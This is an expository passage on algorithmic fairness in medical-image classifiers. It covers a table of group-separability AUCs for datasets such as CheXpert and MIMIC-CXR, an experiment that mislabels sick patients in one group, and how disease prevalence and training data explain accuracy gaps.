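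The harm to the mislabelled group is smaller in the second case but harder to detect. Both groups lose accuracy equally, so a fairness criterion that compares them may not reveal the harm.

Jones and colleagues measured separability by training classifiers to predict the group itself. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

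| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

For each of 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, one study labelled 25% of the sick patients in a single group as healthy. It trained ten disease classifiers on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them with the original labels.

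Where separability was below 0.9, neither group lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. At higher separability, the mislabelled group tended to lose more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed. For sex in MIMIC-CXR, however, the other group also did worse. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model had learned the two sexes separately and so had less data for each.

The results fit the theory, but the type of image, the size of the dataset or the difficulty of the diagnosis could explain part of the pattern. Every combination above 0.9 uses chest X-rays, and every one below it uses photographs of skin or an eye. PAPILA is also the smallest of the datasets, which makes a real loss of accuracy harder to detect there.

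In a further test of the proposed mechanism, Jones and colleagues froze each disease classifier and retrained its last layer to predict the patient's group. When the images contained more information about the group, so did the features of classifiers trained on biased labels, but there was no significant relationship for classifiers trained on the original labels. These results support the mechanism and suggest that biased labels lead a network to learn the patient's group.

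Alloula and colleagues found that a group's share of the training data had more effect when its features were further from those of other groups, so separability may also influence how much scarcity matters.

### Separating training data from other causes

Differences in disease prevalence can produce an accuracy gap even when a classifier treats two groups identically. Suppose a classifier detects 70% of sick patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones, whatever their age. If 10% of younger patients are sick, its accuracy on them is 88%. If half of the older patients are sick, its accuracy on them is 80%. Comparing the age groups separately among sick and healthy patients removes this 8-point gap, but differences in severity can still make a disease easier to see in one group than in another.

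To trace a gap to the training data, researchers have to change that data and measure the effect. Bell and Sagun did this with FairFace by varying the number of images per group, which explained only part of the gap. In the pacemaker experiment, a correlation in the training data caused a gap between the sexes, although neither sex was rare. Jones and colleagues traced a loss of accuracy to wrong labels, which balancing the number of patients would not correct.

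No comparable experiment exists for the commercial systems in *Gender Shades* or NIST's tests, because only the developers can retrain them. Uneven training data is the most likely explanation for subgroup gaps in false positives in face matching, but photograph quality is at least as likely to explain the gaps in false negatives.
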